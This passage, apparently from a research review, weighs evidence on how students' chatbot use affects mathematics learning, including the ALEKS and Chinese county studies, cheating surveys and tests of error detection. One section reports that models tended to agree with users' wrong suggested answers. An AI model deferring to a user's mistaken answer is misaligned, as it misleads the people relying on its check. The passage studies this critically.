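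Even a meta-analysis without errors can mislead if some of its studies let students use the AI during the final test. In the Turkish experiment, the plain chatbot greatly raised practice marks but lowered exam marks, so its effect on "performance" would depend on which marks a reviewer recorded.

Suppose a reviewer averages ten studies of equal size. In six of them, students use the chatbot during the final test and score 1.2 SD higher than the comparison group. In the other four, students take the test without it and score the same as the comparison group. The average is a gain of 0.72 SD, although nobody has learned anything extra. Adding a hundred more studies with the same mixture would make this average more precise but no more accurate as a measure of learning. The problem gets worse as models improve, because a better chatbot raises the scores of students who can use it during the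 test.

Missing studies can also inflate an average. In a study with about 75 students in each group, a gain usually has to exceed 0.32 SD to be statistically significant. If the true gain were 0.1 SD and journals published only significant gains, every published study of that size would report at least three times the true gain, and so would an average of all of them.

Bartoš and co-authors reviewed nearly 70 meta-analyses. Several meta-analyses can include the same studies and repeat the same faults, so a large number of them is weaker evidence than it may seem. A reader needs to know how many separate experiments there were, what the comparison group did, and whether students had the AI during the test.

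Averaging also hides differences that matter to schools. The yearly gain in Tennessee was about 0.06 SD over both years combined. A simple average of this gain and the results from Sierra Leone and Maryland is −0.02 SD, which would suggest that AI tutors have no effect. A headteacher would learn more from asking which of the three places the school most resembles and whether its teachers have time to plan lessons around the tool.

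## Records of students' ordinary use of AI

In the trials in Tennessee and Maryland, most students made little use of the AI their school supplied. Students are much keener on tools they find themselves. By June 2025, about 80% of secondary students in one Chinese county reported using generative AI, though no researcher had given it to them. Researchers can use ordinary school records to follow such students for years, far longer than the experiments and trials lasted.

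These records are harder to interpret, because students choose whether to use AI and marks change for many other reasons. To deal with this, one large study from 2026 compares problems that are easy to paste into a chatbot with problems that are not, and another from the same year compares students' marks before and after the date they say they began using AI.

### Less time on word problems

ALEKS is an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. Sina Rismanchian, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, and four employees of McGraw Hill, the publisher that owns ALEKS, analyzed 3.2 million records of students learning topics there between 2015 and 2025. Their paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, divides the topics into two types. A word problem, such as one about mixing two solutions, is all text, so a student can paste it into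 a chatbot and copy the answer within seconds. A graph problem requires the student to read a picture and move points or lines on the screen, which is much harder to do with a chatbot.

If students use AI to avoid work, they should spend less time on word problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but about as long as before on graph problems. If they have simply become faster or less patient, both times should fall. This is a difference-in-differences comparison between types of problem instead of groups of people. The researchers estimated

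Yⱼₜ = δⱼ + τₜ + β · Wⱼ · Aₜ + uⱼₜ

Yⱼₜ is the average logarithm of the time students spent on topic j in quarter t. δⱼ is that topic's usual level, so each topic is compared with itself, and τₜ covers anything that affected all topics in that quarter, such as a new intake of students. Wⱼ is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems. Aₜ is 0 before ChatGPT's release and then rises by one each quarter, and uⱼₜ is what the other terms leave unexplained. The main estimate is β, the extra change in Yⱼₜ for word problems, compared with graph problems, in each quarter after the release.

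For college students, β was −0.0284. Because the times are in logarithms, this means the time fell by about 2.8% every quarter (e^−0.0284 ≈ 0.972). Over 11 quarters, it fell by about 27% (e^(11 × −0.0284) ≈ 0.73).

| Students | β per quarter | Change after 11 quarters | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −0.0012 | −1% | −9% to +7% |
| Middle school | −0.0086 | −9% | −15% to −3% |
| High school | −0.0341 | −31% | −37% to −25% |
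| College | −0.0284 | −27% | −34% to −19% |

One would expect this age pattern if AI were the cause, since older students do more of their work alone and have freer access to chatbots.

FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes the change as a drop from about four minutes per word problem to less than three. But most students may not have changed at all. The researchers suspect that a minority who spend only seconds on each problem pull the average down, and an average of logarithms is very sensitive to such short times. Suppose an honest attempt takes four minutes and pasting takes 20 seconds. If students paste one problem in eight, the average of logarithms shows a 27% reduction, but the total time spent on word problems falls by only about 11%.

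The figure of 27% also depends on the assumption that the decline was steady. When Rismanchian and colleagues assumed a single drop at ChatGPT's release, they got 10% for college students. A curve that fit the data better gave 42%, but it implied that students at first spent longer on word problems, which makes little sense as an effect of AI. Word problems had been getting slightly slower than graph problems before ChatGPT, and allowing for that trend raises the estimate to 36%. The decline appears under all of these assumptions, but its size is uncertain.

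One statistical check did not support a fall. The researchers think the method broke down because the quarter effects absorb nearly all the relevant variation. That explanation is doubtful, since the quarter effects are the same for both types of problem and so cannot absorb a difference between them. Other checks strongly supported the result, including one that shuffled the labels "word" and "graph" 1,000 times, but outside analysts should examine the one that failed.

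### The same kinds of problem under supervision

Students might have spent less time on word problems because they had become better at them. To test this, Rismanchian and colleagues used a placement test, also run by ALEKS, that more than 400 American colleges and universities use to decide which mathematics course new students may take. Some students take it under supervision in a testing center, and others at home.

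Over the 11 quarters, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by about 12% in 7.7 million answers from unsupervised tests. In about 4.5 million answers from supervised tests, this relative time did not change, with a margin of error of about 3%.

Students who had become quicker at word problems would have been quicker in the testing center too. The best explanation is that many students got outside help when nobody was watching. A chatbot is the obvious source, since ALEKS added no AI tutor or AI-written hints of its own during these years. This is the study's most convincing result, but it concerns what students did during a test, and they could have cheated without having learned any less beforehand.

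### Correct answers without AI

Students who do badly on the placement test can practice in ALEKS and then take it again. Rismanchian and colleagues used the second test to measure how much students had retained. ALEKS chooses most of the test's questions based on the student's earlier answers, which would distort a comparison over time, so the researchers used only the one extra question in every 30 that it picks at random. This left only 6,698 supervised answers.

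The researchers used the same kind of regression, but replaced the time with the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. β was −0.0260, and e^(11 × −0.0260) is about 0.75, so the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems.

The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, so a 25% fall in the odds lowers the chance of being right by less than 25%. A student with a 70% chance has odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33. A 25% fall brings the odds to 1.75, which is a chance of 1.75 / (1 + 1.75), or about 64%.

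| Chance before | Odds before | Odds after a 25% fall | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 43% |
| 70% | 2.33 | 1.75 | 64% |
| 80% | 4.00 | 3.00 | 75% |
| 90% | 9.00 | 6.75 | 87% |

FutureEd confuses odds with probability. It reports that correct answers to supervised word problems fell from about 80% to about 60%, and calls this a reduction of roughly 25% in the odds. That drop would cut the odds from 4 to 1.5, or by more than 60%. The regression estimated a reduction of roughly 25% in the odds, which would lower a student's chance of answering correctly from 80% to 75%.

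Even this smaller loss is uncertain. The 6,698 answers are spread over 66 questions and 22 quarters, an average of fewer than five per question per quarter. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time (p = 0.037). The margin of error runs from a 2% fall in the odds to a 44% fall, so a student who started at 70% might end at anything from 57% to just under 70%. When the researchers assumed a single drop at ChatGPT's release, the margin of error included a change of zero.

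On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85%, which would raise a 70% chance to about 81%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI is the only plausible reason for scores to rise on unsupervised tests and fall on supervised ones. But the two changes could have separate causes. Students who use a chatbot during an unsupervised test will score higher on it, whatever they have learned. The fall on supervised tests might come from something else that affects word problems more than graphs, such as weaker reading. The data begin in the summer of 2020, so all the scores from before ChatGPT date from the pandemic or soon after, when schooling was far from normal.

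The researchers also could not see which students used AI. The records of study time and the test results come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether those who rushed through word problems were the ones who later got them wrong. McGraw Hill's role is another reason for independent analysis, although a finding that students learn less from some of its own exercises runs against its commercial interest. The researchers offer to share anonymized data on request.

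Multiplying the logarithm of the odds ratio by 0.55, a rough conversion, gives a loss of about 0.16 standard deviations (SD). This is close to the 0.2 SD that Bastani and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found in experiments with chatbots that gave answers freely. But the ALEKS estimate covers all students, including those who never used AI, so if AI caused the loss, the students who used it must have lost more than 0.16 SD on average.

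Rismanchian and colleagues suggest setting more problems that are hard to hand over to AI, which would take fewer resources than supervising everyone. They acknowledge that this may not work for long, because models can increasingly read images and operate a web browser. As graph problems become easier to outsource, they will become less useful for comparison with word problems.

### Exams and homework in a Chinese county

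In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) studied 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China, about 90% of the secondary students enrolled there. Unlike the ALEKS researchers, they had information on individual students' use of AI, because a survey in June 2025 asked students whether they used generative AI and when they had started. The local education bureau supplied up to 30 months of results from monthly closed-book exams, along with marks for weekly homework. Students collected and submitted homework on a digital platform, which recorded how long they took.

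The researchers used difference-in-differences. They took everyone who started using AI in a given month and measured how much their marks had changed since the month before, then subtracted the change over the same period among students who never used it.

The two groups can begin with different marks, because the method compares each group with its own starting point. The comparison is valid only if, without AI, the users' marks would have changed by the same amount as those of students who never started using it.

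Nobody can observe that directly, but in the ten months before some students began using AI, their marks moved in parallel with those of students who never used it, and the two groups' averages differed by only about 0.2%.

Because students started using AI at different times, a simpler regression partly compares new users with students who started earlier. If the earlier users' marks are still falling, this comparison understates the new users' loss. In this study, the estimated average loss across all months of AI use was 10% with the simpler regression and 13% when users were compared with students who never used AI.

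The losses grew for about six months and then leveled off. The figures below, except those for the entrance exams, are averages for the sixth to tenth months after students started. Percentages for marks are relative to the average mark without AI.

| Outcome | Change | Change in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Homework marks | +18% | +1.9 |
| Time per homework assignment | −19 minutes, from about 64 | – |
| Monthly exams, average of all subjects | −20% | −1.4 |
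| Monthly exams, mathematics only | −22% | −0.84 |
| High-school entrance exam, after two years or more | −24% | −1.5 |
| College entrance exam, after two years or more | −18% | −1.3 |

The loss in mathematics was 22%, the same as the average for science and mathematics subjects together. The loss was larger in social science subjects, at 27% on average, and smaller in English (17%) and Chinese (9%). More students reported using AI in mathematics (66%) than in any other subject.

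Henkel (2026) points out in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?* that the study gives little information about the quality of the exams. Teachers wrote and graded the monthly exams themselves and might have changed them as more of their students started using AI. But marks also fell by about 23% on exams that were identical across the county's schools, so changes by individual teachers are unlikely to explain the result.

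### Homework that students hand over

Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% averaged less than 50 minutes per homework assignment, faster than almost any student without AI. These students got very high homework marks, about what one would expect from the chatbots they used, and very low exam marks. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that they were outsourcing at least part of their homework.

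The researchers inferred this from times and marks, without seeing any chatbot conversations. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, goes further and writes that about half of the AI users essentially stopped doing homework independently. That is the share who took less than 45 minutes, which the researchers call "full" outsourcing. These students probably did hand over much of the work, but we can't determine how much from the time alone. Henkel also notes that the platform measures homework time only indirectly, by recording when a student opens and submits an assignment, so the measured time can include breaks.

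The remaining fifth spent about as long on homework as students without AI. Their homework marks were higher than those of students without AI who took the same time, which suggests they used AI. The two groups' exam marks were similar. The remaining fifth had not been unusually strong students beforehand. Henkel takes this as a sign that they used AI as an aid and still did the thinking themselves.

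A minimum homework time would not necessarily solve the problem. These students may have had stricter parents or a better idea of how to learn with a chatbot, and a student who lacks both could leave the assignment open and spend the extra 20 minutes on something else. Strömberg and colleagues similarly warn against reading the link between homework time and exam marks as cause and effect.

Homework marks became a poor guide to learning. Among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with higher marks did worse on exams.

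### Whether AI caused the fall

Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the World Bank's Human Capital Project, asks in the bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* whether something else could have both lowered students' marks and led them to use AI. In parts of China, for example, many parents leave home to work elsewhere, and their children's marks tend to drop. A child who has lost a parent's help with homework might well turn to a chatbot.

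Strömberg and colleagues reply that such events can't explain most of the loss, because marks rarely fall so far without AI. Only five students who were not using AI saw their average exam mark drop by more than 20% over six months. Parents presumably also left home in 2022 and 2023, when few students used AI, yet such drops were almost unknown. Demombynes accepts this but thinks family troubles could account for a small part of the loss, which would make the true effect of AI somewhat smaller.

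Students who reported more AI use had larger losses. Those who reported up to an hour a week lost about 5%, and those who reported five hours or more lost about 30%. We would expect this if AI caused the loss, but the heaviest users may have been students who had already lost interest in school.

The start dates are a bigger weakness. In June 2025, students were asked when they had first used AI, which for some was more than two years earlier. Teachers told them to look up the registration date in their apps, but the researchers could not check whether they did. Marks did not start falling before the reported dates, as they would have if many students had given dates that were too late. If students gave dates that were too early, perhaps because they had registered and then forgotten about the app, the fall would look more gradual than it was, but its eventual size would be about right.

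The earliest start dates are hard to believe. The first estimates, for February 2023, cover students who said they had started using AI in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT was also banned in mainland China, though some students got around the ban, and Doubao, one of the most popular Chinese chatbots, did not launch until August 2023. Yet the estimated loss for these students was already about 25%. Either they had unusual access to much weaker tools, some of the dates are wrong, or something other than AI lowered their marks.

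This matters most for the entrance exams, where the losses of 24% and 18% come from students who had used AI for at least two years by June 2025. They had therefore started by June 2023, before Doubao existed and when few students were using AI. Across all AI users, many of whom had started recently, the loss was about 7% on each exam. The researchers attribute the smaller loss to the exams covering several years of material, much of which recent users had learned before they started using AI. That explanation is reasonable, but the 7% average is much firmer evidence than the figures for the earliest users.

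### How large the loss is

Demombynes calls a loss of 1.4 SD "extraordinarily large" by the standards of education research. It would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. For comparison, he cites a study of AI tutoring in Nigeria that found a gain of 0.31 SD.

The loss of 1.4 SD looks large partly because it is measured on each student's average across seven to nine subjects. Averages vary less from student to student than marks in a single subject do, because a bad result in physics can be offset by a good one in English. If the average mark without AI is set at 100, the SD is 14.7 for the all-subject average but 26.2 for mathematics alone. The loss of 20 points in the average is therefore 20 / 14.7, or 1.4 SD, while the loss of 22 points in mathematics is 22 / 26.2, or 0.84 SD. Strömberg and colleagues explain that most other studies use single subjects,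 and that measured this way their own effects are about half as large as they first appear.

A loss of 0.84 SD is still very large. It would take an average student to about the 20th percentile, and it is more than four times the loss in the Turkish experiment. Strömberg and colleagues consider the two results similar because exam marks fell by 22% in one and 17% in the other. SD is the better comparison here, since the Turkish percentage is large mainly because the average mark was so low.

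Some of the gap could be real, since the Turkish students used AI in only four sessions and the Chinese students used it for months. Students who fail to learn one topic may also struggle to follow the next. But the loss looks too large for the homework time saved. The researchers estimate that AI users spent 2.2 to 2.8 fewer hours a week on homework, which is only 5% or 6% of their total study time, because they did most of their studying in class. To explain a 20% fall in exam marks, the researchers suggest that homework practice teaches more per hour than other kinds of study, that students who skip it learn less in class, and that those who outsource weekend homework probably outsource other work too. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not measure any of them.

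The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size. Chinese students who started using AI probably learned less, as the Turkish students with the plain chatbot did. But the estimated loss of 0.84 SD is too uncertain for schools to plan on until researchers find a similar loss elsewhere, with better records of when and how students used AI.

### Who lost most, and how the loss changed

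Students in the top third before AI lost 24%, compared with 16% for those in the bottom third. The stronger students may have lost more because they had been learning more from doing their own homework. Boys lost slightly more than girls, mainly because they reported using AI for more hours.

Younger students also lost more, 24% in grades 7 to 9 compared with 17% in grades 10 to 12. On ALEKS, by contrast, the change was much larger in high school than in middle school. Differences in supervision might explain both patterns. Chinese teachers told the researchers that older students had more supervised work and less freedom to use AI, whereas older students in the United States usually have more freedom. The comparison is loose, though, because one study measured exam marks and the other measured study time.

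The loss for each new user shrank over time. Among students who had used AI for exactly five months, it fell from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025. The loss also shrank among students who said they had started in October 2022, so a change in the kinds of students starting can't fully explain the decline. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students or teachers were learning to adapt. Chatbots improved greatly over the same period, so at least in this county, losses per student did not grow as answers became more accurate. However, the early dates are doubtful, so the 25% figure is uncertain and the decline may be smaller than it looks.

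The damage across the county grew because many more students were using AI. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI lowered the average exam mark across all students, users or not, by 3.4% over the two school years to June 2024, and by 9.9% by June 2025. Individual teachers could easily have missed the damage because most see only their own subject. Without AI, a student's average across all subjects hardly ever falls by 20% in six months, but their mark in a single subject does about 4% of the time.

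## Surveys, chat logs and tests of whether people catch mistakes

Strömberg and colleagues asked Chinese students whether they used AI, and most figures on students' use of AI come from similar questions. The answers depend on the wording and on how honestly students respond.

### How many students use AI, and for what

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, found that 43% had used a chatbot to help solve a math problem for school. One in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. The survey's question about math does not separate students who wanted a hint from those who copied a solution.

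Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reports a survey of 1,017 teenagers in spring 2026, of whom 70% used AI for schoolwork. Among these users, 25% used AI's answers unchanged, 31% rewrote them to sound like themselves, and 35% corrected or improved them. But 43% asked AI to check an answer after finishing the assignment, and 40% asked for feedback on an answer they had written first. Students could pick several options, so many probably both copy and check. The figures cover all subjects, and the mix may be different in mathematics, where an answer such as "x = 7" doesn't need rewording.

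Estimates of overall use vary widely. College Board's *New Research* (2025) reports the highest, and the RAND survey in Schwartz and Diliberti's *More Students Use AI for Homework* (2026) gives an estimate between the highest and lowest.

| Survey | Students | When | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College Board | High school | First half of 2025 | Using generative AI for schoolwork | 84% |
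| McClain and colleagues | Ages 13 to 17 | Autumn 2025 | Ever using a chatbot for help with schoolwork | 54% |
| Schwartz and Diliberti | High school | December 2025 | Using AI for homework | 63% |
| Common Sense Media | Ages 13 to 17 | Spring 2026 | Using AI for schoolwork | 70% |

Age explains part of the spread, because younger students use AI less. Wording may also contribute, as "generative AI" is a broader term than "chatbot". The trend in use is clearer than its level, since RAND surveyed students more than once. The news site K-12 Dive reports that between May and December 2025, the use of AI for homework rose from 49% to 63% among high-school students and from 30% to 46% among middle-school students.

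### Why reports of cheating can stay flat

In 2023, researchers at the Stanford Graduate School of Education found that the share of high-school students who admitted to cheating had stayed flat after ChatGPT's release. One of them, Denise Pope, said that schools had never treated help from a parent or tutor as cheating, and that students wondered why they could not use ChatGPT the same way. A student who sees a chatbot as that kind of help can start using one every night and still truthfully report no cheating.

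Students disagree about which uses of AI count as cheating. In the RAND survey, 45% said that getting direct answers to homework was cheating, according to the California School Boards Association's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*. Schools often don't make this clear. About a third of students told RAND that their school had a schoolwide policy, and 35% of those surveyed by Common Sense Media did not know or understand their school's rules.

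Embarrassment lowers the figures further. In *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' use of AI. About 60% said they used it, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* Other students, asked to explain the gap, mostly pointed to shame and the fear of seeming incompetent. However, KQED notes that students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI. The true figure could lie anywhere between 60% and 90%, or even outside that range.

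A list experiment estimates how many people have done something without identifying who did it. In a survey on cheating, for example, half the students see four harmless statements, such as "I have missed a lecture", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I have used AI to cheat". If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30% of students have cheated with AI. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates in May 2023. Their estimate was nearly three times the share who admitted cheating when asked directly, according to The Cheat Sheet's *Research*.

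Unclear rules and embarrassment can together hide a large change. Suppose that in one year 12 of 100 students copy homework from classmates, all 12 regard this as cheating, and 9 admit it in a survey. Two years later, 40 of 100 students hand in answers from a chatbot instead. If 18 of them regard that as cheating and 9 of those 18 admit it, the survey result is again 9%.

The cheating rate in the largest survey of undergraduates should therefore be read as a minimum. More than 95,000 students at 20 American research universities answered the survey in spring 2024. Kapoor reported in a 2026 interview with Igor Chirikov, who led the study, that at least 9% of those who used AI had cheated with it. The share was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. Chirikov's team asked about cheating indirectly, which should reduce underreporting from embarrassment, but students still had to recognize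 that they had broken a rule. Chirikov said the data already felt old.

Survey questions would be more useful if they were about what students did rather than whether they cheated. A student can say whether they handed in an AI answer unchanged without judging whether the rules allowed it.

### What students type

Students' plans are a poor guide to how they use a chatbot. Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026), in *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning*, studied 112 ninth-graders at three academically selective schools in Germany. The students took a short mathematics test, then used a general-purpose chatbot to prepare for another test on turning real situations into mathematics. Before chatting, they chose what kind of help they wanted, such as an explanation or the solution to a particular problem. Their later requests matched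 these choices about 33% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by chance.

The students sent 880 relevant messages, and 82% were requests for help. Only 2% evaluated the chatbot's reply or the student's own progress. The researchers sorted the requests into four types:

| Type of request | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| How to do something | 28% |
| An explanation of an idea | 26% |
| The answer | 24% |
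| Confirmation of an answer or of the student's reasoning | 22% |

Abdelghani and colleagues called the first two types understanding-oriented. For each half of a student's chat, they subtracted the share of the other two types from the share of understanding-oriented requests. They then measured the change in this score from the first half to the second. A student who makes three requests for understanding and one for an answer in the first half scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the second half has one request for understanding and three for answers, it scores −0.5, so the change is −1. The average change was −0.2, so students' requests shifted, on average, toward getting or confirming answers.

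Ninety-five students completed both tests, and 89 of them made requests in both halves of the chat. Among these 89, students whose requests shifted toward understanding from the first half to the second did better on the second test, which they took without AI. After adjusting for the first test and other measures of use, a shift 1 SD larger was associated with a test score 0.29 SD higher (margin of error 0.10 to 0.49 SD), or about 8 percentage points. Neither total time in the chat nor the overall share of understanding-oriented requests helped predict the score.

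This result is fragile because the average student made only about six requests, three in each half. Switching one of those three from an explanation to an answer would move a student's change score by 0.67, slightly more than its standard deviation of 0.64. The researchers also did not control how students asked for help. Students who were following the material may have asked better questions as they went on, and would have done well on the test anyway. An experiment could settle this by prompting randomly chosen students to ask for explanations in the second half.

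AI companies hold far larger records, but their published categories can be too broad to answer this question. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (Hiray, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of ChatGPT use by Chatterji and colleagues (2025), including OpenAI researchers. In that analysis, most conversations involved "practical guidance" or "seeking information". A student who asks for a hint and one who asks for the whole solution could both fall under practical guidance. Google's analysis of its tutor's messages in Sierra Leone was more specific. It described how often the chatbot gave solutions, but that doesn't show how much students learned, since a student can learn little even from a good hint.

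### Whether people notice wrong answers

Ibrahim and colleagues stress that over-reliance is a behavior, distinct from the feeling of trust. A student who distrusts chatbots may still copy a wrong answer because checking takes time. Models also present mistakes in the same fluent, confident language as correct answers, so readers can't identify mistakes by the style.

For *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023), Collins, Jiang and colleagues had people ranging from undergraduates to professors use three OpenAI models to help prove university-level theorems. The participants rated each reply for correctness and helpfulness on scales from 0 to 6. The two ratings usually went together, but one GPT-4 reply scored 2 for correctness, meaning that it had several critical errors, and 4 for helpfulness, because it outlined a correct proof and named a useful theorem.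 Collins and colleagues warned users to check replies carefully, since mistakes can be subtle.

Those participants had noticed the errors, so the reply could still help them. A beginner might not notice them. *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to o1-preview solved 85.5% of college algebra problems, but only 56.6% of their tutoring conversations were free of errors. A conversation gives a model many chances to make a mistake. If each of ten replies independently has a 95% chance of being correct, all ten will be correct only about 60% of the time. Current models make far fewer errors, but they are still more likely to make one in a longer conversation.

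A newer experiment, Ren's (2026) *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, measured how often people accept wrong advice. Ren gave 342 Chinese undergraduates 24 multiple-choice tasks on logic, probability, tables, graphs and the credibility of claims. Everyone first answered alone. One group then gave a final answer without help, another consulted ChatGPT, and a third consulted ChatGPT and answered three short questions before deciding, including what would make them reject its recommendation. ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.4, was wrong on about a third of the tasks.

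When ChatGPT was wrong, students' final answers matched its recommendation 62% of the time without the three questions and 40% of the time with them. Confidence rose by 8.9 points on a 100-point scale among students who used ChatGPT without the questions, compared with 1.5 points among those working alone. The questions added about 18 seconds to each task, which is little time if they prevent a third of such errors.

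But Ren's figures are inconsistent. In every 100 tasks, ChatGPT gave the group without the questions about 34 wrong recommendations, and students matched about 21 of them (62%). Ren reports that students matched ChatGPT on 59 of the 100 tasks, so they must have matched about 38 correct recommendations. Even if they answered correctly all 13 times they rejected a wrong recommendation, they would have got only 51 tasks right, but Ren reports 72. At least one of these figures must be wrong, possibly the 62%.

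The 62% would be hard to interpret even if it were correct. Ren counted a match whether or not the student had changed their mind, and some students had probably chosen the same wrong answer before they saw ChatGPT's. The tasks also didn't involve students' own money, which people might be more careful with. The Turkish experiment is better evidence that students miss errors, since the chatbot's arithmetic mistakes clearly lowered their practice marks.

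### Where models still go wrong

Models that solve routine problems almost perfectly can do much worse on problems that only look routine. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested models from eight companies in June, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models averaged 96% on 50 textbook probability exercises but 59% on 20 problems designed to mislead intuition. The best, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, scored 84% on the misleading problems.

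One of these problems is a disguised version of the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant should then switch. In the new version, two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but the contestant wants a particular "golden" sheep that the host cannot tell from the ordinary one. The host opens another door to reveal a sheep, which turns out to be the ordinary one.

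Over 300 games, the contestant would pick the golden sheep, the car and the ordinary sheep about 100 times each. The host reveals the ordinary sheep every time the contestant has picked the golden one and about half the time they have picked the car, but can't reveal it when the contestant has picked it. The ordinary sheep is therefore revealed in about 150 games, and staying wins the golden sheep in 100 of them. The contestant should stay, yet several models recommended switching, which is the answer to the famous original puzzle. A user who half remembers that puzzle would probably find the recommendation convincing.

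Asking a model to check an answer can fail in a similar way. Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to each misleading problem and presented it as the user's opinion. Accuracy fell by 11% relative to the earlier scores, and by 34% when the opinion came with faulty reasoning written by another model. So if a student copies a wrong solution from one chatbot and asks a second to confirm it, the second may agree. It would be safer to give the second chatbot only the problem and then compare the answers.

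The 59% comes from only 20 misleading problems, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet such errors. Companies have released stronger models since June, and these would probably do better. Step-by-step reasoning already helped considerably on these problems, but it did not clearly protect against users' wrong suggestions.

Hiray and colleagues tested 11 models on 1,800 questions about interest, fees and payments, which they wrote from 27 real credit-card agreements. The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, came within 5% of the correct figure on about 79% of the questions. Newer models have since come out. The researchers also cite a survey commissioned by the British bank Lloyds, in which more than half of adults used AI for personal finance.

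Few of the errors were arithmetic. Hiray and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that scored as well as the best. In 70% of them the model had applied the wrong formula or rule, and in 54% it had missed a condition, such as a minimum fee. Only 14% contained a numerical slip, such as miscounting the days in a month. Some answers had more than one fault. Having models write a short program to do the calculation raised accuracy by 1 to 6 percentage points, but the answer is still wrong if the program uses the wrong interest rate.

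### A slip that costs $23.63

One error that Hiray and colleagues describe is applying a card's interest rate for purchases to a cash withdrawal, which often carries a higher rate. Suppose a card charges 20% a year on purchases and 30% on cash, with no other fees. A borrower who needs $4,000 for 30 days could withdraw it on the card or take a credit union loan for a flat charge of $75. The borrower asks a chatbot what the card would cost.

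- With the purchase rate: 4,000 × 0.20 × 30/365 = $65.75
- With the cash rate: 4,000 × 0.30 × 30/365 = $98.63

If the chatbot uses the purchase rate, the card looks $9.25 cheaper than the loan. The borrower takes the cash from the card and pays $98.63, which is $23.63 more than the loan would have cost. Someone who did this every month for a year would lose about $284.

Repeating the calculation would not expose the mistake, because 4,000 × 0.20 × 30/365 is $65.75. The borrower would have to open the agreement, which typically runs to about 9,000 words in Hiray and colleagues' collection, and find the separate rate for cash. The calculation is a correct solution to the wrong problem, as with the faulty formal statements that Lean accepts.

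### When better models let more errors through

Checking is worth the trouble if the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost. Suppose a check takes time worth $2 and an undetected error costs $50. As the model improves, errors become rarer, and those that remain are harder to find. In these invented figures, the user checks only when the expected saving is more than $2:

| Model's error rate | Chance that a check finds the error | Expected saving from a check | Does the user check? | Errors that get through |
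|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | $8.00 | Yes | 4% |
| 10% | 70% | $3.50 | Yes | 3% |
| 5% | 60% | $1.50 | No | 5% |
| 1% | 50% | $0.25 | No | 1% |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, more errors get through because the user stops checking. This is not necessarily a bad decision. At 10%, the user loses an average of $1.50 to errors and spends $2 on checking, for a total of $3.50. At 5%, the user loses an average of $2.50 to errors and spends nothing on checking. At 1%, the user is better off still, and fewer errors get through than at either of the higher rates.

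Users can make the wrong decision about whether to check an answer when they misjudge the error rate or the stakes. Someone who has asked a chatbot dozens of textbook probability questions will have seen it succeed about 96% of the time, and may stop checking just before asking one that most models get wrong. If an error on a mortgage would cost $5,000, a $2 check is worthwhile even at an error rate of 1%, because it would save $25 on average. A habit of not checking homework answers could therefore lead to expensive mistakes elsewhere, especially when someone else bears the loss.

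The evidence that errors are becoming harder to see is stronger than the evidence that people are checking less. In 2023, Collins and colleagues warned of algebra mistakes, which a patient reader can find by working through the lines. The credit-card errors came mainly from rules and conditions, so a reader has to know the agreement to find them. Ren cites older research in which people relied too much on automated advice when the system seemed reliable, but Ren's own experiment did not vary how often ChatGPT was wrong. Researchers could directly test whether people check less when a model is more reliable by randomly assigning groups a model that errs on 20%, 5% or 1% of problems, planting the same mistakes in each group's last few answers, and counting how many people catch them.

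## Whether the lost skills still matter: calculators, curricula and rules

Students who use a chatbot to solve integrals get less practice at integration, but that is a loss only if integration is still worth learning. Few people today can work out a square root by hand, and few see that as a problem. Perhaps people no longer need to do routine algebra and calculus by hand either, now that models do them faster and more accurately than most people can.

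Teachers had a similar argument about calculators. In a 1999 essay for the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, Ralston proposed that schools drop pencil-and-paper arithmetic. Many people at the time wanted to ban calculators in elementary school because they blamed them for students' weak results.

### What the calculator studies found

Hembree's *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (1984) combined 79 reports on calculators in schools, which gave 529 effects on achievement and attitudes. Hembree and Dessart published the findings in 1986. When classes used calculators alongside traditional lessons, the average student's pencil-and-paper skills improved in both routine exercises and problem solving. The exception was grade 4, when children are about nine, where sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills.

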